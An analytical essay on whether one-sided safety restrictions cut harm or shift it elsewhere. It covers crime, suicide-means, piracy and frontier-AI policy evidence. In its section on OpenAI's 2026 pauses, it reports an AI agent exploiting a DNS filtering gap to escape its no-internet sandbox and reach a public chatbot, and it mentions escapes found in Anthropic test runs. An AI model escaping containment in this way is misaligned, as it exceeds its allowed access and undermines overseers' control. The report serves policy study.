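# Do unilateral safety restrictions reduce harm or only displace it elsewhere?

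## What displacement means and how it is measured

A unilateral safety restriction is a limit that one country, platform, host or AI developer adopts while others supplying the same thing have not. For example, a country may order its internet providers to block a piracy site that remains accessible elsewhere, a social network may close a forum whose members could quickly regroup on a rival network, or an AI developer's model may refuse hacking requests that a competitor's model will carry out. Critics of such measures argue that the harm moves to wherever there is no restriction, while defenders argue that some of it disappears, so the total falls. The disagreement is largely about quantities, most of which researchers can estimate.

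The effect of an AI restriction depends largely on how people access the model. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Users often have only hosted access to these models, which run on someone else's servers and which people reach through a website, app or programming interface. Whoever runs the servers can refuse a request or close an account. With an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can download the trained parameters and run them, and the developer cannot take the copy back. The case for withholding the parameters therefore depends on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what other available models and tools already make possible.

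### What users and suppliers do next

Suppose a country blocks a piracy site. Some visitors lose interest and stop. Others keep using the site through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country. This is evasion, meaning continued use of the restricted supplier by getting around the restriction. Others switch to a second piracy site that the order does not mention. This is displacement, meaning that the restricted activity continues with another supplier, in another place or in another form. The operators may also reopen the site under a new address or in a more tolerant country, and visitors who follow them there also count as displaced.

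Harm can also decrease where no restriction applies, for instance if the owners of other piracy sites close them for fear of being next. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits. The number of people in each group depends a good deal on friction, meaning the time, money, skill or risk that a restriction adds to reaching a substitute.

### A formula for net reduction

Set total harm before the restriction at 1. Coverage, c, is the share of the harmful activity that the restriction reaches, because the supplier complies or closes. The remaining 1 − c carries on as before. Within the covered part, a share e evades and does the same harm as before. A share m moves, and each unit of moved activity does k times the harm it used to do. Everyone else stops. Harm afterwards is (1 − c) + c × e + c × m × k, and subtracting that from 1 gives

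**Net reduction = c × (1 − e − m × k)**

In an invented case, a restriction covers 80% of an activity. Of the covered activity, 10% evades the restriction and 50% moves elsewhere, where it is exactly as harmful as before. Harm falls by 0.8 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.5) = 0.32, or 32%, which is well short of 80% but still a substantial reduction given that more of the activity moves than stops. If moving made the activity 20% more harmful (k = 1.2), harm would still fall by 24%.

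Total harm rises, an outcome called backfire, only when m × k exceeds 1 − e. Here that means k above 1.8, so the activity that moved must do much more damage than before. Coverage affects the size of the gain or loss but not which of the two occurs. When fewer people move, the destination has to be worse for backfire to occur. If m were 0.1 instead of 0.5, k would have to exceed 9.

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) studies age checks on adult websites. Its data on time spent on these sites give c = 0.5, e = 0.6 and m = 0.2, so the formula gives a fall of 10% if an hour counts the same on every site.

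The formula describes one moment, so a closure that works for six weeks can score the same as one that works for six years. It does not count harm to lawful users, such as an adult who gives up a legal website rather than upload an identity card. It also ignores imitation: if other countries or companies copy the rule, c rises, and m probably falls because fewer unrestricted suppliers remain. Finally, it holds the uncovered part constant, so any diffusion of benefits would add to the reduction it estimates.

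### Two ways to estimate the effect

Harm changes for many reasons, so comparing its level before and after a restriction is weak evidence of the restriction's effect. Researchers need to estimate what would have happened without the restriction, and most such estimates come from two research designs.

Difference-in-differences estimates the effect of a restriction by taking the change in the restricted place and subtracting the change over the same period in a place without the restriction. The design assumes parallel trends, meaning that the change in the comparison group captures every influence on the outcome over time except the treatment itself (*A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data*, 2025).

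Researchers use synthetic control when no single place makes a good comparison. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2020) defines the synthetic control as a weighted average of untreated units, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. The researcher chooses the weights so that the average resembles the treated unit before the intervention, then estimates the effect from the gap between the two afterwards. Economists have used the method to study the tobacco-control programme that California adopted in 1988, with a weighted average of other states representing California without the programme.

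Displacement biases both designs, because both need comparison units that the restriction doesn't affect. Suppose two towns each have 100 burglaries a year. The first fits better locks and its total falls to 60, but 20 burglaries move to the second town, where the total rises to 120. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second town's change (+20) from the first's (−40), giving an estimated effect of −60. Burglaries actually fell by 40 in the first town and by 20 across both, so the estimate is three times the net reduction.

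Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, shows that any spillover onto nearby comparison areas is subtracted from the estimated effect, so displacement inflates the apparent benefit and diffusion of benefits shrinks it. Two studies of US Empowerment Zones, a federal programme of incentives for businesses to locate in poor neighbourhoods, reached different results. One compared the zones with rejected applicants, which were typically far away, and found significant falls in poverty. The other compared them with areas within 1,000 feet and found no significant effect. Butts points out that both results make sense if the benefits spread to the nearby areas.

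His remedy is to mark every unit near enough to be affected by a spillover and to estimate the underlying trend from units farther away. Distance can be measured by links in a network as well as by geography. But the remedy fails when effects reach every unit, which makes it hard to apply to the internet. If a website with users in every country closes, no country is far enough away to supply the trend.

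The simplest mistake is to count activity at only one group of sites. In the invented case above, let total activity be 100 units, with 80 at the restricted sites. An analyst who watches only those sites sees activity fall from 80 units to 8 and reports a 90% reduction. An analyst who watches only the unrestricted sites sees it rise from 20 units to 60 and reports that the problem has tripled. Across both groups, activity fell from 100 units to 68.

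Philadelphia's 2017 tax on sweetened drinks shifted some sales outside the city. Roberto and colleagues compared Philadelphia with Baltimore, and according to *Effectiveness of implemented global dietary interventions*, sales of taxed drinks fell by 1.3 billion ounces in Philadelphia and rose by 308.2 million ounces just across the city border. Cross-border shopping therefore offset about a quarter of the fall. Displacement on this scale may not be typical. In *Evaluation of Changes in Prices and Purchases*, a synthetic-control analysis of drinks taxes in five US localities, purchases in bordering areas changed by −2.4% on average, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

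*Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, which applies a synthetic control to Google search data, reports that three months after US states passed age-check laws, searches for the main complying adult site were down 51% and searches for a non-complying one were up 48.1%. These changes do not necessarily cancel out, because the percentages have different bases. A 48% rise for a small site can be far fewer people than a 51% fall for a large one.

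### What criminologists found

Police and criminologists argued about displacement long before anyone blocked a website. Situational crime prevention means making particular crimes harder or riskier, with locks, lighting or redesigned buildings, and the standard objection to it was that offenders would go round the corner. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations that allowed some check on this. Since many evaluations looked for more than one kind of movement, they yielded about 570 separate checks, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down by type:

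| What might change | Times examined | Displacement seen | Diffusion of benefits seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of crime | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

Displacement appeared in about a quarter of the checks, and diffusion of benefits slightly more often. In 13 studies that allowed a fuller calculation, spatial displacement was on average smaller than the gain from the measure.

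These percentages are rough. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each evaluation held evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, so the percentages measure how often they found such evidence, not how much crime moved. An offender who leaves for another jurisdiction or takes up internet fraud may never appear in the data. The near-tie in the bottom row depends on the first row, which covers place. Without it, displacement appears in 84 of the remaining 300 checks and diffusion in 52. Users of a piracy site change suppliers, so the rows for target and method are probably the closer analogy, and those rows are less encouraging.

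A later study in Bogotá went against the consensus. In *Place Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) tested more intensive policing and city services and found that crime, especially property crime, moved nearby. They could rule out a reduction in total crime of more than 2–3%. There was only suggestive evidence that homicide and rape fell across the city, by about 5%. They suggest that a police presence deters crimes of passion more easily than crimes of calculation. If so, trades that people enter for money should be among the hardest to shrink by closing one outlet.

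### The domestic gas case

The best-known example of little displacement concerns suicide, even though suicidal people might be expected to switch methods when one becomes unavailable. Suppliers gradually removed carbon monoxide from British domestic gas during the 1960s and early 1970s. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clark and Mayhew, 1988) found that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides kept rising in most other European countries. Domestic gas accounted for 40% of the suicides in 1963 and almost none in 1975.

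According to figures the government gave the UK Parliament, suicides by domestic gas fell from 2,089 in 1964 to 143 in 1973, while suicides by all other methods rose from 3,403 to 3,678 (the 1973 figures are provisional). Even if all 275 extra deaths were displaced gas suicides, only about one in seven of the prevented gas deaths would have moved to another method. In the formula, c is 0.38, e is 0.07 (the gas deaths that remained), m is 0.13, and the net reduction is 30%.

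A larger share may have switched methods than the 1964–1973 counts suggest. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, confirmed the fall in every age and sex group, but also found that suicide by other methods rose, markedly in some groups. Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, in *Method Availability and the Prevention of Suicide*, re-analysed the years 1950 to 1975 and found that drug overdoses offset part of the gain among women and younger men. Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, estimated a 28% rise in suicide by other methods in England and Wales, using a before-and-after comparison over roughly ten years.

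In the Netherlands, gas suicides almost disappeared between 1962 and 1973, but the overall suicide rate rose by 31%. Gas had caused only 14 suicides per million people there, while the rate by other methods rose by about 34 per million, so switching from gas is unlikely to explain most of that increase. In *Crime as Opportunity*, Clark and Mayhew (1989) likewise concluded that a general rise in suicide had masked the benefit in Scotland and the Netherlands, but acknowledged that their data could not rule out displacement.

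Lim and colleagues tested whether people switched to other suicide methods after 29 restrictions on gas, pesticides, medicines and car exhaust. If switching had been complete, a regression relating the change in suicides by the restricted method to the change in suicides by other methods would have had a slope of −1. The slope was −0.06, with a confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.14. This is decent evidence against wholesale switching, although few of the underlying studies modelled earlier trends properly. In the wider literature, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, judged 12 of 20 systematic reviews to be of critically low quality, though they still concluded that several kinds of restriction work.

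The change to household gas worked so well partly because of its coverage. Suppliers changed the gas for whole districts at a time, so no household could keep buying the old kind from someone else. Car exhaust rules applied only to new vehicles, and Lim and colleagues found that exhaust suicides rose in Australia after catalytic converters arrived.

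## The opposing views and the questions that divide them

British households could not buy the old gas from another supplier. But most people who run into a unilateral restriction can go to a competitor, and the case against such restrictions starts from this fact.

### The displacement argument

The argument has four premises, and it weakens if any of them fails.

A restriction can displace harm only if substitutes exist. Their existence is seldom in doubt online, and some leading AI developers concede it in their own field. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier and become widely available.

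Displacement also requires that people can reach the substitutes easily. A user refused by one chatbot can paste the same request into another in under a minute. Companies move less easily than users, but they can choose where to register and where to build data centres. Moving an activity to wherever the rules are lightest is usually called regulatory arbitrage. Lehane has this in mind when he asks Congress for safety rules that would not drive innovation overseas. He argues that standards must eventually cross borders because models, research and expertise already do.

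The critics' argument requires the substitutes to be at least as harmful as what they replace, so that k in the formula is 1 or more. Critics have reason to expect this because the remaining suppliers are the ones that declined to adopt the restriction, and they probably take fewer precautions in other ways too. For example, a forum that welcomes people banned elsewhere has probably chosen to tolerate more harmful behavior.

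Finally, the restricting party must lose influence by acting. The formula leaves out this loss because its effects come later. A platform that expels a group can no longer watch what its members post or remove the worst of it. A developer that stops building frontier models may lose customers, staff, standing with legislators and the chance to study the newest systems.

If everyone moves to a substitute that is exactly as harmful, the restriction is pointless and a nuisance to whoever adopted it, but it does no extra damage. To conclude that acting alone makes the world worse, a critic must show either that the substitute is more harmful (k above 1) or that the restriction causes a real loss of influence.

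### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, draws the stronger conclusion about its own industry. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and committed the company to pause if a model reached the next level before the matching safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

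In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective 8 July), Anthropic argues that a unilateral pause could make the world less safe, because the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers. If one paused to put safeguards in place while others continued without strong ones, the least careful developers would set the industry's pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

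That argument predicts that a pause would increase total risk, but the prediction depends heavily on k, the risk rivals create relative to the pausing developer when they do the same work. Suppose the developer that pauses accounts for 30% of the industry's risk and all of its work passes to rivals. If the rivals create 50% more risk doing that work (k = 1.5), total risk rises by 15%. If they are equally careful, total risk stays the same, and if some of the work is also never done, total risk falls. Anthropic gives reasons to expect rivals to be less careful but doesn't estimate how much less.

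Anthropic also doesn't apply the argument to everything it does. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, it promises to keep its existing protections whatever its rivals do, including filters, called classifiers, that screen for dangerous content. It runs these filters even though a refused user could in principle try another model. By contrast, it lists protecting a model's trained parameters from state-backed thieves only as a recommendation for the whole industry.

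Cost explains much of the difference. Anthropic (2026) said when announcing version 3.0 that it had put the existing protections in place alone and at reasonable cost, but that the higher levels might prove impossible without collective action. An inexpensive filter is worth running even if most of the people it stops go elsewhere, but a pause of several years needs a far larger net reduction in harm to justify it.

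An appendix to the policy contains promises that depend on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make the same case, it will match or exceed their safety measures, even if that requires a delay. If a competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it, though not necessarily by delaying anything.

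These promises apply when Anthropic has a commanding lead and when the whole industry is careful. In the case that worries Anthropic in the introduction, where several developers are close together and at least one is careless, the company says it would strongly consider pausing but has not committed to it.

### Karnofsky's reasons

Holden Karnofsky led the rewriting of the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which gives his own views and not the company's, Karnofsky (2026) says he never thought it was good to get responsible companies to slow down when others won't. He believes that some developers not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. He thought that in the politics of early 2026, a company that stopped to raise the alarm would look deluded, and its rivals would probably find it easier to recruit and raise money. He also argues that the leader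 of a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, so a company that has fallen behind is less likely to bring about a general halt.

Another of Karnofsky's reasons concerns evidence. Anthropic switched on its stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this gap a grey zone and expects it to last. By his reasoning, a company that stopped as soon as it could no longer demonstrate safety would be unable to persuade anyone else to stop.

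He also describes enormous pressure, under the old policy, to find that models had not crossed the next threshold, since crossing it would have required a unilateral pause or slowdown. This is a good argument against rigid tripwires but a weaker one against acting alone, because a law with the same tripwire would put much the same pressure on the same assessors.

Anthropic's policy attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but nobody gains by going first. Karnofsky disagrees on this point: he does not regard the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and he says the present situation does not fit the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of such problems. The difference affects the remedy. Players in a prisoner's dilemma all prefer joint restraint to a joint race, so they would all benefit from an enforceable agreement.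 If some developers prefer a race even to joint restraint, they will not sign one, and only a law can restrain them.

Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances. He objects to promising one in advance because he has little confidence that anyone can specify those circumstances.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI reached a similar position in a different way. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development.

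The framework also lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires the company to first confirm that the risk landscape has really changed. The company must also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

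That last condition sets a minimum for OpenAI's safeguards, but the least careful developer determines what that minimum is. The clause may not last in this form, because *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

### The case for acting alone

Defenders of unilateral restrictions first dispute the premise that switching is easy for everyone. A small obstacle can stop someone whose interest is weak, and the gas figures suggest that it can also stop some people whose interest looked strong. The weapons protections that Anthropic keeps unconditionally partly target people with no more than an undergraduate science education. A well-funded team will look for another model, but someone acting on a passing grudge may not bother.

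Supply is also often more concentrated than talk of endless substitutes implies. Lehane himself describes a handful of well-resourced laboratories at the frontier. If there were five of equal size, a restriction by one would cover a fifth of the market, and a country with three of them could cover 60%. Dozens of suppliers may offer last year's capabilities while only two or three offer the newest.

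Delay can have value even when displacement is eventually complete. Greg Brockman, another OpenAI executive, uses the phrase "defenders window" for the time in which organisations can use the newest models to fix their most important systems, before most attackers have tools of similar strength. Suppose a new model would enable 100 extra break-ins a month, and its developer gives it only to defenders for six months, until a rival releases an equally capable one. The delay prevents 600 break-ins. If the defenders use the time to repair half the weaknesses, the rival's release leads to 50 extra break-ins a month instead of 100. Someone who checked only which model attackers were using in the seventh month would see complete displacement and miss both gains.

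A restriction can also set an example, which raises c in the formula as others copy it. The best evidence for this in AI is the history of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first version. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, count 11 other companies that have done so. They also say these frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, which require frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules, and in it credited the responsible scaling idea to METR, the organisation that first proposed it.

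There is good evidence that one kind of restriction spread, namely writing and publishing a safety framework, which costs a large company little. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea, says that no regulation has come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause, and that legislators find it much easier to require what developers already do. So a cheap unilateral measure can plausibly become a general one, but it is much less clear that an expensive one can. It is also impossible to observe what California would have passed if Anthropic had published nothing.

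Companies can also copy each other in weakening restrictions. Williams and Freund worry that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will treat the 2026 change as an excuse to weaken their own, without adding the new reports and published safety goals that Anthropic introduced in exchange.

The remaining argument for acting alone is moral, and measuring displacement can't settle it. On this view, an actor is responsible for its own contribution, even if others would have done the same in its place. A shopkeeper who sells a knife to a man who has just said he will stab someone can't excuse the sale by saying the man could have bought one next door. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small given what other developers are doing.

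### GovAI's criticisms

Williams and Freund apply several of these points to Anthropic's change of policy. In their view, the old commitment to pause made it more damaging to the company's reputation to release a model without adequate safeguards. A pause would also have been a credible signal that the company took the danger seriously, and might have prompted others to act. They think a published report concluding that the risk is unacceptable but that release is justified anyway will not cause the same reaction. They say Anthropic could have made more promises that do not depend on what rivals do, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. Both would burden the company relatively little.

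Anthropic's old commitment was never absolute. The 2023 text allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in 2024, widened this to cover any developer about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could lower if rivals were lax, but it now starts from weaker ones that it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

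The starting point usually decides the outcome when nobody knows what rivals are doing. Karnofsky says it is very hard to learn the state of competitors' safeguards, or even the capabilities of the models they use internally.

Other critics objected more to the broken expectation than to the logic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that in almost every conversation about the policy, Anthropic employees described it as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Trust also matters for setting an example, since other developers are less likely to match a promise they don't expect the first company to keep.

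Williams and Freund nevertheless came to a more positive view. They largely accept Anthropic's justification and think the collective action problem is real. They had already thought the company was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest account of the constraints to a commitment that nobody intends to follow.

### Backfire, and the view that it depends on the market

Some critics argue that restrictions commonly increase harm rather than just displacing it. When METR introduced responsible scaling policies in 2023, it warned that they could increase risk if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones did not. For online platforms, critics usually argue that a ban drives the most committed members to gather somewhere without moderators or dissenting voices.

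A restriction normally backfires only if the activity that moves becomes much more harmful, but a smaller increase is enough when a few people cause most of the harm. Suppose that 10% of users cause 90% of the harm, and all of them move while everyone else quits. The number of users falls by 90%, but harm falls by only 10%. If the remaining users then become 12% more harmful, total harm is higher than before the restriction. The restriction would still look successful if judged by the number of users who quit, the easiest thing to measure.

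Others reject the general question because they think the result depends on the market, and they see no reason to expect piracy sites, drug markets and AI models to behave alike. The evidence on ordinary restrictions tends to support them. Shoppers crossed the border to avoid drinks taxes in one study but not in another, and in Bogotá property crime seemed to move elsewhere more readily than violent crime.

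If the effect of a restriction depends on the market, restrictions should work best where there are few suppliers, new ones struggle to enter, most users are only mildly interested, and nobody can copy the product. Saying "it depends" could be a way of avoiding the question, but these predictions can be tested. Results that differed as much between similar markets as between different ones would be evidence against this view.

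### If every developer cites the others

The displacement argument has an awkward property. Any developer can use it, and each can point to the rest.

Suppose five developers each serve a fifth of the people who use AI to commit fraud. Whenever a developer shuts these users out, 10% of them give up and the rest spread evenly over the developers still serving them. The first developer to act cuts fraud by 2% of the original total, and the next three cut it by a further 2.5%, 3.2% and 4.6%. The last cuts it by 88%, because its users have nowhere left to go. Each developer can truthfully say that going first would achieve almost nothing, even though all five together could end the fraud.

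The same calculation in reverse shows a weakness in OpenAI's clause. Suppose all five developers have safeguards and one drops them. Fraud rises from zero to 88% of its old level, because everyone who has not given up goes to that developer. Each developer that follows adds less than 5%, so each could argue that its own relaxation does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and by the end no safeguards remain. OpenAI's other condition, that its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, is an obstacle to this.

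Gilad Abiri's essay *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the same trap between countries, in which each government drops safeguards for fear that a rival will pull ahead, and all end up less safe. Abiri adds that leads in AI are short-lived, so a country that gives up safeguards for speed gains little.

None of this makes the displacement argument false. The first developer in the example does achieve only 2%, and a critic who tells it to act anyway should explain how the others will follow. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real but still criticize Anthropic. They argue that if strong regulation is the only remedy, then by its own logic the company should push harder for regulation than it does. That seems a fair test for anyone who uses the argument, because a developer that points to its rivals while opposing rules that would bind them all is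 making an excuse.

Anthropic has built a version of the test into its policy. If it justifies going ahead partly by the risks other developers already impose, it must publish what it knows about their capabilities and safeguards, and report what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. Speaking for OpenAI, Lehane calls for mandatory national rules for the few laboratories at the frontier, and says states should continue to legislate until Congress acts.

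Developers may have trouble agreeing among themselves in the meantime, because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the US government to grant an antitrust waiver for such agreements, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In February 2026 Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any frontier developer would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. Six months later OpenAI said it had paused some AI training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had halted any development over safety. OpenAI had judged that an unreleased model called Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its framework committed it to pausing at that level.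 Two weeks may not count as significant, but a written commitment did lead a company to pause some of its training.

OpenAI paused training again from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the pause to an AI agent that was supposed to have no open internet access while working on an information-retrieval task. The agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company suspended training, evaluation and tool-using runs of its newest models, and decided not to resume the training run in which the escape occurred.

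OpenAI says the halt put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of the company's post of 30 November. That disadvantage is hard to see from outside. The halt lasted only eleven days, and ChatGPT and the programming interface kept running, so customers had no reason to leave. Anthropic's work was also disrupted. It had reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs, found three escapes, frozen part of its training and moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work.

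Permanent safeguards may be a bigger handicap than a short pause. Constantin's August article puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing. Over a year, that would equal the computing used in about 73 days of the monitored work.

The pause is also an imperfect test of the displacement argument because it addressed the danger of OpenAI's own experiments escaping their sandbox. A person who wants help with a cyberattack can turn to another model, but nobody was asking for a sandbox escape, so rivals had no demand to meet. Competitors could make this kind of risk worse only indirectly, by rushing their own experiments to take advantage of the pause.

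Karnofsky's other prediction, that a lone pause would encourage competitors, has not held up well so far among the leading companies. Between the two halts, Amodei called for a slower pace. Constantin reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed him and said OpenAI would match an Anthropic commitment on evaluators. In *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, Altman told Oreskovic (2026) that the industry needed to put competition aside to deal with safety risks. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he also said pacing development would be worth the cost to maintain confidence in US companies.

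This looks more like companies setting an example than rivals seizing an opening. But both companies had suffered escapes at around the same time, and they might have changed course without each other's example. Karnofsky was also thinking of developers some way behind the frontier, and an exchange between two leaders doesn't show what those developers did.

OpenAI itself did not conclude that pausing alone was enough. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits in November (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). The limits would use a shared measure, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. In the post of 30 November, the company argued that a laboratory holding back on its own can lose ground to competitors. It left open where the first limit should fall and how a developer would show that it had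 met the safety requirement.

### The questions that evidence can answer

No study can settle whether an actor should be held responsible for harm that others would have done anyway. Most of the rest of the dispute depends on five factual questions.

| Question | Critics expect | Defenders expect |
|---|---|---|
| Do users give up? | Few do, because another supplier is a click away | Many do, because their interest is weak |
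| Does supply return? | Yes, within weeks and at a similar scale | Slowly or only in part, so the delay has value |
| Are those who move more harmful? | Yes, because they lose moderators and moderate company | No, or too few of them move for it to matter |
| How far does a rule reach? | Only to those who obey it | Further, because others copy it or fear being next |
| Can people copy the restricted thing? | Yes, so one leak or release defeats the rule | Often not, because the supplier still controls access |

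A restriction can look effective on one of these questions and ineffective on another. Most of a site's users may give up while the few who move do more damage, or a market may reopen within a month with half its former trade. A study that answers one question well can therefore leave the net reduction unknown.

Timing matters most for the question about copying. A supplier that keeps a service on its own servers can tighten a restriction that proves too weak, though harm will have been done in the meantime. If people can copy the product, the supplier has to choose its restrictions before release, when there is the least evidence on the other four questions.

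## Piracy enforcement: do blocked users give up or go elsewhere?

Films are easy to copy, so when a court blocks a pirate site, the same films are usually available on many others. If users get around any restriction by going elsewhere, they should get around this one. Piracy is also easier to study than most online harms because market-research firms pay people to let software record the websites they visit. Economists have used these records to follow the same people before and after a block.

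### Three waves of blocking in Britain

In 2012 British courts ordered the six largest internet providers, which together had 98% of the market, to block The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site. Later orders covered 19 more sites in November 2013 and 53 more in November 2014. The sites stayed online, so people abroad and British users with a VPN could still reach them.

Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, measured what users did after piracy sites were blocked. For the 2014 wave of blocking, they had monthly records of 24,620 British internet users from August 2014 to February 2015. For the two earlier waves, the tracking company would release only averages for ten groups of at least 200 people, sorted by how often they had used the blocked sites.

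The orders applied to almost the whole country at once, so there was no unblocked group of British users to serve as a control. The researchers instead compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light users and non-users, because the more often people had visited those sites, the more access they lost. This is a difference-in-differences design in which the treatment varies with prior use instead of being yes or no.

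The results depend on the kind of piracy site. Torrent sites such as The Pirate Bay list files that users download from one another. Cyberlockers store files on their own servers, and link sites let users search for files held on cyberlockers.

| | May 2012 | November 2013 | November 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites blocked | 1 | 19 | 53 |
| Visits to the blocked sites | Down 80–95% | Down 80–90% | Down 88% |
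| Visits to other piracy sites | Torrent sites up, cyberlockers unclear | Cyberlockers down, torrent sites unclear | Down |
| Visits to VPN sites | Up | Up | Unclear |
| Affected users' visits to paid streaming sites | No lasting change | Up 8% | Up 7–12% |

The 2014 range comes from running the same estimate on two samples. In the full panel, each extra monthly visit a person had made to the blocked sites was associated with a 1.04% rise in visits to paid streaming, an average of 7% across affected users. Among only the people whom the software tracked for all seven months, the figures are 1.69% and 12%. The 2013 result is less certain because it rests on ten group averages, and a more cautious test gives a p-value of 0.08, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

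These percentages describe a small amount of viewing. After the 2014 block, affected users visited paid streaming sites 2.37 times a month. The block accounts for 0.16 to 0.25 of those visits, or about one extra session every four to six months. Scaled up to Britain, that is 0.9 to 1.5 million extra sessions a month and perhaps 44,000 to 60,000 new subscribers, or 2–3% of Netflix's British growth that year. Affected users without a paid service had been visiting the blocked sites about 6.5 times a month, so most of the lost piracy did not turn into paid viewing.

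The panel's averages suggest that piracy may have fallen after the 2012 wave. That wave is usually cited as proof that blocking one site is futile, which is fair as far as legal viewing goes. After the block, the heaviest group of Pirate Bay users made about 220 fewer visits a month to that site and only about 22 more to other torrent sites. Eight of the ten groups visited other torrent sites less than before. In the statistical analysis, heavier Pirate Bay users moved towards other torrent sites relative to lighter ones. This displacement is real but small compared with the fall in visits to The Pirate Bay. Actual downloading probably fell by less than visits did, because some users may have made fewer but longer visits, or found copies of The Pirate Bay at addresses that the company did not count.

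The apparent fall in visits to unblocked piracy sites in 2014 should also be interpreted cautiously. These visits were already falling among heavier users before the block, and Danaher and colleagues make no claim about the size of the effect. People selected because they pirated heavily for three months will also tend to pirate less in the next three, even without a block. And watching one film can count as two visits, one to a link site and one to the cyberlocker that hosts the file, so blocking link sites reduces visits to unblocked cyberlockers even if no one separately decides to use them less.

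### Search costs as the explanation

Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference between the waves to the effort of switching to an unfamiliar site. A user who loses one piracy site probably knows another, but one who loses most of the familiar sites at once has to find a new one, work out whether its files carry malware and learn how it works. Some people then find it easier to pay for Netflix.

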